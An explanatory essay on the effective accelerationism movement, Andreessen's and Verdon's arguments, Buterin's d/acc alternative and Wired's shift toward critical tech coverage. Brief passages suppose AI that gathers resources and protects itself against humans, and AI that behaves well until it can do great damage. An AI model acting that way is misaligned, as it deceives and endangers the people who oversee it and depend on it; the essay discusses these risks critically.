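# Wired's coverage of effective accelerationism, 2023 to 2025

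## What is effective accelerationism, and who promoted it?

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its followers believe that faster and less regulated technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence, is good for civilisation. Its best-known figure is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos", and its most powerful ally is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Wired covered both men between 2023 and 2025.

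The name plays on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. Some effective altruists prioritize existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. Accelerationists call people who fear this "doomers" and people who want to slow development "decels". Much of the dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. E/acc builds on techno-optimism, a broader and older belief that technology is the main source of human progress and that more of it will solve most problems.

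### The argument from physics

Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the doctrine in July 2022. They start from a theory by the physicist Jeremy England about how life arose. Living things take in free energy, which is energy that can do work, and give off heat. England's idea is that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and spending it. The theory draws on a result in statistical physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

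P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy (roughly, disorder) that the process produces, and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is exponentially unlikely to run in reverse. Jezos and bayeslord apply this to history as a whole. They write that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to entropy.

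The founders extend this principle to AI. Two bacteria burn more energy than one, they argue, so life that copies itself spreads, and evolution is a special case of the principle. Intelligence helps because a creature that spots patterns finds more resources. Companies and states also compete for resources, which under capitalism tend to flow to the groups that are useful to civilisation as a whole, and this is why the founders call capitalism "a form of intelligence". They conclude that because AI adds more intelligence to the system, people should speed up its development, or at least not hinder it.

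The physics supports only the start of this argument. The theorem compares a process with its reversal and does not rank a market economy against a planned one. England's account of life's origin is a hypothesis, and nothing in it is specific to capitalism or AI.

A bigger problem is the step from what is likely to what people should do. If physics favours civilisations that use more energy, such civilisations are likely, but it doesn't follow that they are good or that anyone ought to hurry them along. The argument also needs the premise that people ought to promote whatever the universe tends towards. Jezos and bayeslord come close to asserting this when they write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". One reader replied beneath their notes with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because the will of the universe is that her nutrients should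 feed younger things.

Verdon has since offered better premises. In a December 2023 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says that consciousness is precious and that civilisation must grow to preserve it. He also appeals to a responsibility towards future people, since a larger civilisation could support far more of them. This second premise gives a moral reason for growth that doesn't depend on thermodynamics, and many effective altruists who worry about extinction hold something very like it. If so, the two movements disagree mainly about the factual question of whether building AI faster makes a large and flourishing future more or less likely.

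Physics supports Verdon's case less than he supposes. He declines to estimate the probability that AI kills most people because, he says, civilisation is too chaotic for anyone to forecast. He argues that we have only the laws of physics to go on, and that they imply the system will grow. But a world in which machines had replaced people could also keep growing and burning energy. The founders partly accept this. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and Beff considers himself a post-humanist. They add that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but give no evidence. Verdon was more reassuring on the podcast. He thinks the most likely future is one in which humans augment themselves with AI and live alongside AI that has no biological anchor.

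The movement also measures progress by energy use. Verdon talks of climbing the Kardashev scale, on which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. A Type I civilisation can use the energy available on its planet, Type II the output of its star, and Type III that of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous with the formula K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, which puts it at about 0.73. A thousandfold rise would add 0.3, bringing it to around Type I. The scale does not measure who uses the energy or how well they live.

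### Markets as a safety measure

The founders, Jezos and bayeslord, also argue against regulation on grounds somewhat separate from physics: an economy is a chaotic system, information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and officials work from models simple enough for a person to grasp. They think even a state that could see everything would fail to steer the economy. They also cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, by which the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Rules that make everyone behave alike, they argue, reduce that variance and so slow adaptation. The analogy is suggestive, but "fitness" in the theorem means success at reproducing, which can harm others, as when bacteria evolve resistance to the antibiotics a patient needs.

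Verdon applies the same thinking to AI safety. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. Customers would then avoid unreliable systems, and the market would select for the ones that do as people want, much as people bred dogs from wolves. Independent auditors would appear without a government order, because buyers would want proof of reliability. He thinks heavy regulation would mostly help the big companies that get to write it.

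His own fear is that a cartel of a few firms and the government will have sole control of powerful AI. He borrows the idea of fault tolerance from quantum computing, where engineers spread information over many parts of the machine so that damage to one part does not destroy the information. He wants power over AI spread out in the same way, with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, not far behind those of the leading companies. He had a recent example of the risk of concentrated power in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where a few board members had dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and nearly brought the company down.

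Fridman objected that markets suffer from bad information and manipulation. Verdon answered that this is why people need free speech, which seems a weak reply. Liability works when someone survives to sue and the culprit can pay. Customers can punish the faults they notice, but an AI that behaved well until it was able to do great damage would keep its customers until then. The worry about concentrated power is more persuasive, and many people who fear AI catastrophe share it. They would add that competition can push companies to cut corners.

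### From a newsletter to Trump's supporters

The founders met on Twitter Spaces, the live audio rooms of the site now called X. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a diyhpl.us transcript of a March 2023 conversation, Beff Jezos recalls that they talked about the meaning of life, then "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it. The earliest known e/acc newsletter followed in May 2022, from four pseudonymous accounts: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. Jezos announced the movement as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that several users replied by asking what e/acc was. Verdon says he wanted to counter the pessimism about technology then spreading online. He thinks such pessimism is self-fulfilling, because people who expect a worse future do less to build a better one.

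By the summer of 2023, wealthy investors were using the label. Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their public profiles.

That December, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Verdon, who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, a company that builds AI hardware based on thermodynamics. A voice analysis by the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver supported the match. Forbes defended the disclosure as being in the public interest. Verdon called it doxxing, or publishing someone's private information against their will. He said the reporters had also gone through company filings and his private Facebook account and contacted his investors, and that he confirmed his identity because they had cornered him. He argued that anonymity had let people judge his ideas on their merits, and that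 powerful people now knew where to apply pressure. He has a point, but he also ran a company that stood to gain from faster AI development, and his readers could not take that into account without knowing who he was.

In 2024 some of the movement's backers moved towards Donald Trump. Andreessen, who had supported the Democratic Party, backed Trump's campaign after growing disillusioned with the Biden administration over antitrust policy, cryptocurrency regulation and a proposed tax on billionaires. After Trump won, Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name when commenting on the result, and other investors looked forward to lighter regulation. The movement and Trump's campaign were linked by some shared supporters and a shared dislike of regulation, but this does not show that Trump's supporters at large had adopted the movement's ideas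 about thermodynamics.

### Andreessen's manifesto

The movement reached its widest audience through an essay that mentions it only in passing, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Andreessen argues that growth can come from population, natural resources or technology, but that only technology can sustain it forever, because rich countries are losing people and resources are limited. He adds that more technology can solve any material problem.

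He says markets are the best way to organise all this, because buyers and sellers have the relevant knowledge and it never reaches a central planner. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. The figure describes how innovators and the public divide the benefits, but does not compare any particular technology's benefits with its harms.

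Andreessen had already argued in a June 2023 essay that AI would save the world, and here he goes further. AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and much else, so he calls the deaths that result from slowing it down "a form of murder". This argument is one-sided because he counts the lives lost to delay if AI turns out to be safe, but not the lives lost to haste if it turns out to be unsafe. He also wants much more nuclear power, a thousandfold rise in energy use and a world population of 50 billion or more.

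He then names his enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. He says a "mass demoralization campaign" has run for six decades under names such as existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management and de-growth. He also names central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, the ivory tower and the Precautionary Principle, the rule that society should hold back a technology until it has good evidence of safety. He blames that principle for the failure to build more nuclear plants.

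Andreessen lists existential risk and tech ethics together and treats them as parts of one campaign. This is odd, because AI ethics critics and people who worry about extinction often disagree about which dangers deserve attention. The critics stress present harms, such as bias, labour exploitation and concentrated power.

Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one. Fortune (2023) called the manifesto a political-economic tract defending infinite growth and libertarian capitalism, which seems more accurate given how much of it concerns markets and the state. The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Beff Jezos and bayeslord, as well as Kevin Kelly and Louis Rossetto, who ran Wired in its early, similarly exuberant years.

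### Land, the effective altruists and Buterin

Another of the saints is Nick Land, the British philosopher most closely associated with accelerationism before e/acc. Land sees capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society, and readers associate his work with the disintegration of the human species once AI improves enough. Jezos and bayeslord credit him with the view of capitalism as intelligence, and Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from him. Both versions are much more optimistic than Land's, but they differ from each other. Andreessen insists that the machine serves people, who will always be the masters of technology. Verdon is closer to Land because the future he imagines may not need human bodies, but he cares whether consciousness survives and spreads.

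Effective accelerationists disagree with effective altruists about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. Effective altruists who focus on AI want companies to be cautious, because an AGI whose goals differ from ours might kill everyone. Accelerationists mostly think this risk is negligible, and say that if it were real, decentralised markets would handle it better than a government could.

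Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is somewhere between the two. He published *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) in response to Andreessen's manifesto, six weeks after it appeared. He agrees that the benefits of technology are enormous. Life expectancy rose over the past century, with only temporary drops during the world wars. But he thinks the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead in the right direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades in which concern about the climate attracted engineers and public money.

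Buterin also thinks AI is unlike the printing press or the telephone because it is a new type of mind that may overtake ours. He argues that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, and that humans could get in the way of both. He admits this is speculative but notes that the argument has survived more than a decade of scrutiny, and that machine-learning researchers in a 2022 survey put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5–10% on average. He also shares Verdon's fear of concentrated power, because automated surveillance and robot armies could let a tiny elite hold down a country without anyone else's cooperation.

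Buterin's alternative is "d/acc", which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). The idea is to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air, without giving more power to a central authority. He argues that simply decentralising e/acc would not be enough, because where attack is easier than defence, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a strongman who offers protection and then stays in power permanently.

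Buterin also concedes to the AI safety community that building good things may not be enough if superintelligence might be only five years away. His first essay had little about slowing down the bad ones. He would start with legal liability, as Verdon would, though he expects militaries to escape it. If liability seemed too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies sign off every week. Probably no one in e/acc could accept this, since it would allow the whole industry to be shut down centrally.

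### Standing in 2026

The promoters of e/acc are still active, though one forum essay calls it mostly dead. On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reposted a podcast episode, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023). In *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, on the a16z crypto show, Verdon and Buterin debated whether anyone can steer acceleration and whether AI should slow down. The firm rebroadcast the debate on 9 April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Since both programmes belong to Andreessen's firm, they are better evidence that Verdon still has a powerful host than that he still has a large following.

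## How did Wired's attitude to Silicon Valley change?

In the 1990s, Wired would probably have welcomed effective accelerationism. Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe launched the magazine in 1993, with Kevin Kelly as executive editor. Rossetto told readers that the digital revolution was bringing social changes whose only parallel was probably the discovery of fire. By the time Andreessen published his manifesto in 2023, the magazine had become much more critical of the industry.

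Dave Karpf, an academic who studies the internet and politics, is one of the closest readers of the early magazine. He told Hendrix (2022), in *Rescuing the Future from Silicon Valley*, that he read 25 years of issues in about six weeks in 2018. He isn't a neutral reader, because he spent about 15 years in various roles with the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, and environmentalists were among the most frequent targets of early Wired.

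### Friendly interviews and a famous bet

Rossetto's libertarianism led him to technology. By the late 1980s, Karpf writes, he believed that digital technology and free markets would liberate the public, while governments and the established media became irrelevant. His magazine celebrated conservatives such as the writer George Gilder and the politician Newt Gingrich, and criticized Al Gore.

Karpf's *That old WIRED ideology* illustrates this outlook with three interviews from 1994. The cable company TCI and the telephone company Bell Atlantic had just abandoned a $33 billion merger. Wired's David Kline asked John Malone, TCI's chief executive, what had gone wrong, and Malone blamed the government. He promised that the cable industry would build a network for ordinary consumers by 1996 if someone would help by shooting Reed Hundt, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. Kline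 suggested that Malone say for the record that he was joking.

Kline was just as gentle with Bell Atlantic's chief executive, Ray Smith, though Smith told a different story. He said Malone's remarks about cutting dividends had turned shareholders against the deal, and that TCI had run short of cash after the commission cut cable rates by 7%. Wired pictured Malone as Mad Max and Smith as Conan the Barbarian.

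Wired ran a plain photograph of Hundt in a suit. John Heilemann opened that interview by asking him why he was so unpopular. The magazine's introduction repeated several of Malone's accusations as fact, and Hundt defended himself in a letter to the editor. Karpf points out that Wired never considered whether lower cable bills might be good for customers. Smith had cited Philadelphia's many cable companies as proof of competition, but when Karpf lived there a decade later, Comcast was the city's only cable company.

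A former Wired editor replied beneath one of Karpf's essays that critics overstate the magazine's optimism. The editor wrote that Wired aimed to announce how much the new technology would change, and that nobody claimed to know exactly where it would lead. This may be fair to much of the magazine, but it doesn't explain why Wired asked a regulator hard questions and the executives he regulated easy ones.

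Wired also criticized people who predicted environmental disaster. In February 1997 Ed Regis profiled the economist Julian Simon as "The Doomslayer". In 1980 Simon had bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over ten years. Ehrlich expected population growth to make them scarce. Simon won $576.07, and Regis treated the result as proof that fears about resources and pollution were false.

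The bet is weak evidence for that. Metal prices were unusually high in 1980, so Simon had picked a good year to start. Karpf cites a later simulation in which economists ran the same bet over every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, and Ehrlich's side won 63% of the time. Ehrlich's predictions of famine and ruin were still badly wrong. The air and water had also become cleaner since the 1970s, but Regis did not consider that environmental laws might deserve some of the credit.

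Kelly admired Simon's bet and wanted one of his own. In 1995 he interviewed Kirkpatrick Sale, who had written a book praising the Luddites, and bet him $1,000 that by 2020 the world would not be close to a convergence of currency collapse, war between rich and poor, and environmental disaster. The judge eventually ruled for Kelly but gave Sale the point on the environment. Karpf says this is the only interview in which he has found Kelly asking a combative question.

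### The appeal of "getting it"

Wired had more than 100,000 subscribers within a year, despite covering dry subjects such as cable mergers and commodity prices. Streeter (2005) explains its appeal in *The Moment of Wired*. In the early 1990s, politicians and large companies expected an "information superhighway", an orderly network that government would help to start and established firms would run. But the people who first discovered the internet were often office workers who typed their own memos. Wired told these workers, who were watching their bosses struggle to catch up, that they were the vanguard.

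Rossetto modelled the magazine on the early Rolling Stone, and liked to say of the mainstream media that "they just don't get it". Streeter thinks the phrase flattered readers and discouraged argument, since anyone who raised a doubt risked looking as if they didn't get it either. Rossetto didn't need to be right for the phrase to have this effect, and his own first issue did not mention the internet. Accelerationists' talk of "doomers" and "decels" has a similar effect.

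Streeter's history also shows how Andreessen benefited from this style of coverage. In October 1994 Wired's Gary Wolf profiled him as a young rebel taking on Microsoft. Andreessen had helped write Mosaic, an early web browser, and his new company, Netscape, was one of about ten trying to make money from it. When Netscape sold shares to the public the following year, it had no profit and almost no revenue. Its publicist had promoted Andreessen as a rock star, and Streeter argues that this might not have worked without Wired. He can't prove it, and he notes that a columnist elsewhere had hailed Mosaic as the internet's breakthrough program four months before Wired did. Still, when Andreessen complains that society used to glorify technology and has stopped, he is describing his own experience.

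Karpf and Streeter mostly agree about Wired's politics. Streeter adds that readers wanted rebellion and self-expression as well as free markets, and that the hope of getting rich made this combination exciting.

### Is the manifesto a 1990s revival?

Karpf replied to Andreessen's manifesto within days, in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* (2023). He argues that Rossetto used to claim, as Andreessen does, that the media and the government were frightening people to cling to power, and that only a culture of pessimism could stop progress. Karpf says the optimists of the 1990s had some excuses, because the Cold War had just ended, the technology industry was small, and people could judge the commercial internet only by its promise. Andreessen was writing after thirty years of results, as one of the most powerful people in the industry.

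Andreessen's economic views closely match those of early Wired. He borrows Simon's description of people as "the ultimate resource" and concludes, as Simon did, that more people means more ideas and more abundance. He lists "the limits of growth" among the names of the campaign against technology, and early Wired attacked much the same idea when it attacked Ehrlich. His complaint about "Communists and Luddites" resembles Kelly's attack on Sale. His trust in markets and dislike of regulators would have fit easily in the Malone interview.

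Andreessen is open about the influence of 1990s Wired. His "patron saints" include Rossetto and Kelly, along with three people Karpf counts among the magazine's voices in that decade, Gilder, Simon and Stewart Brand. He leaves out Metcalfe, who co-founded the magazine and was its president, and Nicholas Negroponte, the early investor who wrote its back-page column.

Other parts of the manifesto have no obvious counterpart in the old magazine as Karpf and Streeter describe it:

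- Andreessen puts AI at the centre, with his argument that delaying it costs lives, and counts talk of existential risk among his enemies.
- Early Wired's villains were mostly outsiders, such as regulators and environmentalists. Andreessen adds "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", and as Karpf points out, many of the people who do this work are employees of technology companies.
- Rossetto expected governments to fade away. Andreessen wants America and its allies to be strong, and says that military strength flows from technology.
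- Alongside the e/acc founders and Nick Land, the saints include Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who later helped to write the Fascist Manifesto. Andreessen also paraphrases Marinetti's 1909 manifesto, replacing poetry with technology.

The change in attitude to the state may matter most for what came later. Tech Policy Press says the 1990s ideology returned in 2025 with Andreessen as its leading representative, at a time when competition with China had made military contracts attractive to the industry. A writer in Fortune (2026) who met Andreessen in the mid-1990s remembers him as a cheerful internet idealist and says he is no longer liberal.

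Karpf is therefore right about most of the economics, but when he charges that Andreessen has learned nothing new, he leaves out the AI argument. On AI, Karpf argues that speed is not the only choice. AI will develop differently if the money is in weapons than if it is in laboratory science, or if government agencies must audit systems for bias before using them. This is a good objection to treating technology as something that can only be sped up or slowed down, and Buterin made a similar one. But Karpf mentions existential risk only in passing and calls it low-probability without saying why, so he doesn't settle the dispute between accelerationists and the people they call doomers.

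### Seven editors

Rossetto's magazine sold plenty of subscriptions and advertisements but never made a profit, because he spent the money on online ventures. He tried and failed twice in 1996 to sell shares to the public. By 1998 the publisher Condé Nast had taken over, and Rossetto and Metcalfe were gone.

Wired's optimism about technology mostly survived the magazine's sale. Karpf compared the staff lists from before and after the sale and found about 90% of the editorial and creative team still in place. He counts seven editors-in-chief up to 2026 and describes much of the magazine's first two decades as boosterism. There were exceptions, such as Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a bleak essay about where technology was heading, which Katrina Heron published after succeeding Rossetto as editor. Under Chris Anderson, from 2001 to 2012, the magazine became optimistic again, though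 it ran fewer fawning profiles of business moguls.

Karpf dates the real change in Wired's attitude to between 2017 and 2020, under Nick Thompson, when the public was losing patience with the big platforms and Wired broke many stories about them. He says technology billionaires began to despise the magazine around then. Wired therefore became critical of Silicon Valley before e/acc existed, and before the editor whom the magazine's opponents now blame took over.

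Wired had two editors in chief between 2023 and 2025. Gideon Lichfield, who had held the job since March 2021, announced in May 2023 that he was leaving, according to Roush (2023), in *Wired hires Drummond as next editor in chief*. Condé Nast named Katie Drummond, previously at Vice Media, as his successor on 10 August. Her start date was 28 August, according to TheWrap's *Katie Drummond Named Wired's Top Editor After Exit From Vice*. She had been in charge for seven weeks when Andreessen published his manifesto.

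AP reported that Drummond soon set up a politics team because a presidential election was coming and she wanted reporters on the overlap between technology and politics. In early 2025 the team covered the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive inside the federal government. Wired identified the young engineers working for Musk and revealed that members of his staff had access to the Treasury's payment systems. Greenwell (2026), in *No Fanboys Need Apply*, credits editors Tim Marchman and Leah Feiger with greatly expanding the politics staff and overseeing this coverage.

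Wired gained 62,500 American subscribers in the first two weeks of February 2025, according to an Associated Press report quoted in *Wired's coverage of politics is paying off* (Roush, 2025). Drummond attributed the increase to the Musk coverage in an interview that Roush (2025) excerpted in May. Over the whole year, Wired added more than 200,000 paying subscribers and its US subscription revenue rose 24%, a spokesperson told Press Gazette. By June 2026, it had more than 500,000 paying subscribers, according to *Wired launching forum-style app as added subscriber benefit* (Tobitt, 2026).

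These figures show that many people wanted this reporting, but not that it was fair. That demand also gives Wired a commercial reason to keep going after Musk and his allies.

### Scrutiny or hostility?

Drummond defends the change by arguing that the industry is worth trillions of dollars and is extraordinarily powerful. She told Status that Silicon Valley deserves the same minute-by-minute attention that the New York Times gives the White House. She also rejects the criticism that Wired has strayed from its techno-optimist roots. *How Drummond has remade Wired* (Roush, 2026) quotes a New York Times profile in which she said that anyone who still can't see why Wired covers politics is "either willfully ignorant or a complete idiot".

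Karpf agrees with her and calls her editorship Wired at its finest, though he has written for the magazine and is not a fully independent judge. His history of Wired does support one part of her argument, because it shows that the magazine was already covering politics when it promoted Gingrich and cross-examined Hundt.

Many people in the industry see the change as hostility. In March 2026 Trae Stephens, who co-founded the weapons company Anduril, wrote on X that a once-great newsroom had sunk to "speciously-sourced gossip columns", and proposed buying the magazine. Garry Tan, the Y Combinator head who had put "e/acc" in his profile in 2023, backed him in *Trae Stephens Wants to Buy Wired. He's Right*, which argues that Wired's editors now see Silicon Valley as a centre of power to police, when they should be trying to understand it as a frontier.

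Tan's best example of what the magazine used to do is a 2011 article about Sujoy Guha, an Indian scientist who had spent three decades developing a reversible male contraceptive. Stephens remembered the article, and years later the investment firm Founders Fund backed a company working on a similar product. Tan fears that a newsroom busy with powerful people will miss scientists like Guha. This worry is reasonable, since reporters covering DOGE have less time to visit obscure laboratories.

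Tan's evidence of bias is more mixed. He objects that Wired's list of the most dangerous people on the internet in 2025 included Musk, Trump and Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, but left out Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, though he admits that it included Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. He complains that a job advertisement referred to "tech oligarchs", a loaded term for people the new reporter would have to cover. He also mentions that Wired published articles by a fake freelancer and withdrew them after learning that AI had written them. This was an embarrassing failure of checking, but it has little to do with hostility to technology. Tan also describes Wired's long 2024 profile of Stephens as fair.

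None of this bears on the accuracy of the DOGE stories. Stephens, who sells weapons to the military, and Tan, who funds start-ups, also have an obvious interest in friendlier coverage. They complain mainly about Wired's choice of subjects and its tone, and they are right that both have changed.

Tan proposes a new owner, who could keep the good reporters but change whom they answer to. Wired's history offers little evidence that this would change its coverage. Condé Nast's takeover in the 1990s barely altered the magazine's outlook, and the company owned it during both Anderson's boosterism and Drummond's investigations. A more determined owner might still change that outlook. In *WIRED's Editor on Elon, Trump & Silicon Valley's War on the Press*, Newcomer (2026) interviewed Drummond in May about why Stephens and the investor Peter Thiel would want to buy Wired or dismantle it.

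## What did Wired publish about Andreessen, Verdon and their movement?

Wired had turned critical of Silicon Valley by 2023, but independent sources record only a few of its pieces that discuss the promoters of e/acc, and there may be others. One replied to Andreessen in June 2023, and the rest date from 2025. The text of these pieces was unavailable, so their titles, dates and subjects come from references, a podcast listing and other outlets.

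### The essay Wired answered

On 6 June 2023 Andreessen posted *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words (Andreessen, 2023). He argues that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, and that AI will give everyone more of it. He imagines a patient AI tutor for every child and an AI assistant for every scientist. He also expects wars to kill fewer people, because commanders with AI advisers will make fewer mistakes. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, objects that countries at war often want to kill a lot of people, and that better advice would help them do it.

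Andreessen calls the fear of AI a moral panic, a "social contagion" that convinces people a new technology will destroy the world or society. He says electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all caused one. He concedes that many technologies have done harm and that a panic may start from a legitimate worry, but he thinks people in a panic exaggerate the worry, which makes real problems harder to deal with.

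We can't judge from past panics whether the current one is mistaken. Andreessen relies on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about technology, and Jacobs asks whether it includes anyone whose warning came true. If it contains only false alarms, it can't show how often alarms are false.

Andreessen also questions the motives of people who want regulation. He divides them into "Baptists", who sincerely fear disaster, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit, as smugglers did when America banned alcohol. His bootleggers include chief executives who want rules that keep out competitors, and researchers paid to study AI risk. As an example, he says the biggest banks are much larger now than they were before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. His warning that regulation can protect large companies is reasonable, since they can afford lawyers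 and paperwork that a start-up can't. But Andreessen has a financial interest too, because his firm invests in AI companies.

Andreessen has two main arguments against the idea that AI might kill everyone. The first is that AI is code that people own and control, so it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But the worry doesn't depend on AI being alive. A chess program isn't alive, and it can still beat the person who wrote it. His second argument is that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and can't say how we would know that danger was near. This is a better challenge, and it gives researchers a reason to design tests for dangerous behaviour. Andreessen then calls the AI risk movement an apocalypse cult. Jacobs, who doesn't find extinction plausible himself, notes that this doesn't answer the question.

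In his June essay, Andreessen distinguished between two groups of critics. One group worries about hate speech and misinformation, and he feared that they would censor AI as, in his view, they had censored social media. In his October manifesto, he placed both groups in a single campaign.

### His claims about jobs and wealth

Andreessen thinks people who expect mass unemployment commit the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to divide between people and machines. He argues that machines raise output per worker, so prices fall. Customers then have money left over, and new firms hire people to make whatever they spend it on. Wages rise too, because employers compete for workers and pay them according to the extra output that one more worker adds. He says people feared outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world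 had more jobs at higher wages than ever.

He is right that the amount of work isn't fixed. But his argument also needs people to be the ones who do the new work. Earlier machines took over some tasks, and workers moved to others. If AI can do the new tasks as well, a firm that wants to meet new demand can buy more AI instead of hiring. Andreessen considers the case in which machines replace all existing labour, and replies that entrepreneurs would employ as many people and AIs as they could. Perhaps they would, since computing power is limited and some of it would have better uses. The trouble is the wage. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work equally well for c dollars, and firms can get as many machines as they want, the wage w for that work can't stay much above c:

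w ≤ c

AI companies are trying to make c as small as possible. Falling prices would help, because a low wage would buy more. But Andreessen himself says that housing, education and health care have resisted new technology, so some of a family's largest bills might be the last to fall.

Andreessen also denies that the owners of AI would take most of the wealth. He says owners make the most money by selling to everyone, so customers capture most of the value. His example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and then sold cheaper models, making Elon Musk the richest man in the world. The example shows that a product can spread widely while the profits go to a few people, which is roughly what critics of inequality fear.

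Andreessen accepts only one of the five common worries about AI, that it will help bad people do bad things. Most such acts are already crimes, he says, and governments can use AI for defence. His greatest fear is that China will dominate AI. He therefore wants American companies to build it as fast as they can, with no regulatory barriers to open-source models.

### Lichfield's reply, and the October manifesto

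Gideon Lichfield, Wired's outgoing editor in chief, responded to Andreessen on 8 June with an opinion piece, "Marc Andreessen Is (Mostly) Wrong This Time". Its web address includes the words "labor" and "politics", which suggests that Lichfield discussed the argument about jobs, but independent sources don't describe his reasoning.

Wired was less sympathetic than at least one prominent technology writer, Ben Thompson, who interviewed Andreessen that month. In the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, Thompson wrote that he generally agreed with Andreessen's view of AI, though he pressed him on some arguments. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reports that Andreessen told Thompson he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

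Wired does not seem to have answered the October manifesto directly, though many others quickly did. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), published the next day, said the 5,221-word text went wrong near the end. Meyer's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Fortune, 2023) treated it as a sequel to the June "screed". TechCrunch ran a headline asking when Andreessen had last talked to a poor person, and a Washington Post columnist called the manifesto a self-serving cry for help. Karpf published his reply, *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, in his own newsletter, not in Wired.

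It's hard to prove that Wired never replied to the manifesto, because a longer story may have discussed it. Lichfield had already answered the June essay, which makes many of the same points about AI.

### Andreessen's politics and Verdon's chips

*The World According to Marc Andreessen*, an episode of WIRED's podcast "Uncanny Valley", is about how Andreessen went so quickly from major supporter of the Democratic Party to top adviser to the Trump administration. The official description covers his career from Netscape to his role as an "unpaid intern" at DOGE, and doesn't mention e/acc or AI. The listing has no date, but it describes the DOGE role as current, so the episode is probably from 2025.

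In 2025, Wired also reported on Extropic, Verdon's chip company. *Extropic's Thermodynamic Chips Could Make AI "10000x" Energy-Efficient* (Times of AI, 2025) credits Wired in its account of the launch, but independent sources don't confirm the titles, authors or exact dates of Wired's reports.

An ordinary chip simulates randomness by doing precise arithmetic, and every operation uses energy. Extropic's chip contains probabilistic bits, or pbits. Natural electrical noise flips each pbit between 0 and 1, and a programmer sets how often it comes up 1. The company hopes that AI programs can avoid much of the arithmetic by drawing random samples directly from this noise.

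Verdon told Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool* that AI suits such a device because it is all about shaping probability distributions. This is true of generative AI in a broad sense, but today's language models spend most of their energy calculating the probabilities of possible next words. Picking a word afterwards is cheap. To save much energy, Extropic therefore needs different models, or a way of converting existing ones. One candidate is the energy-based model, which gives each possible state x a number E(x), called its energy, and makes low-energy states more likely:

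P(x) ∝ e^(−E(x))

Noisy circuits can settle into such a distribution physically. In its summer update, Extropic (2026) described a compiler meant to translate ordinary computations into models of this kind.

Extropic's existing hardware is modest. Its *Thermodynamic Hardware* dates the first test chip, X0, to early 2025 and says it generates samples from simple probability distributions. *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) presents the company's first product, a research platform that connects such chips to a conventional processor. Early adopters had it by summer 2026. The next product, a card called Z1 with over 4 million pbits, should reach its first users in 2027. The company already offers a simulation of Z1 that runs on ordinary graphics chips.

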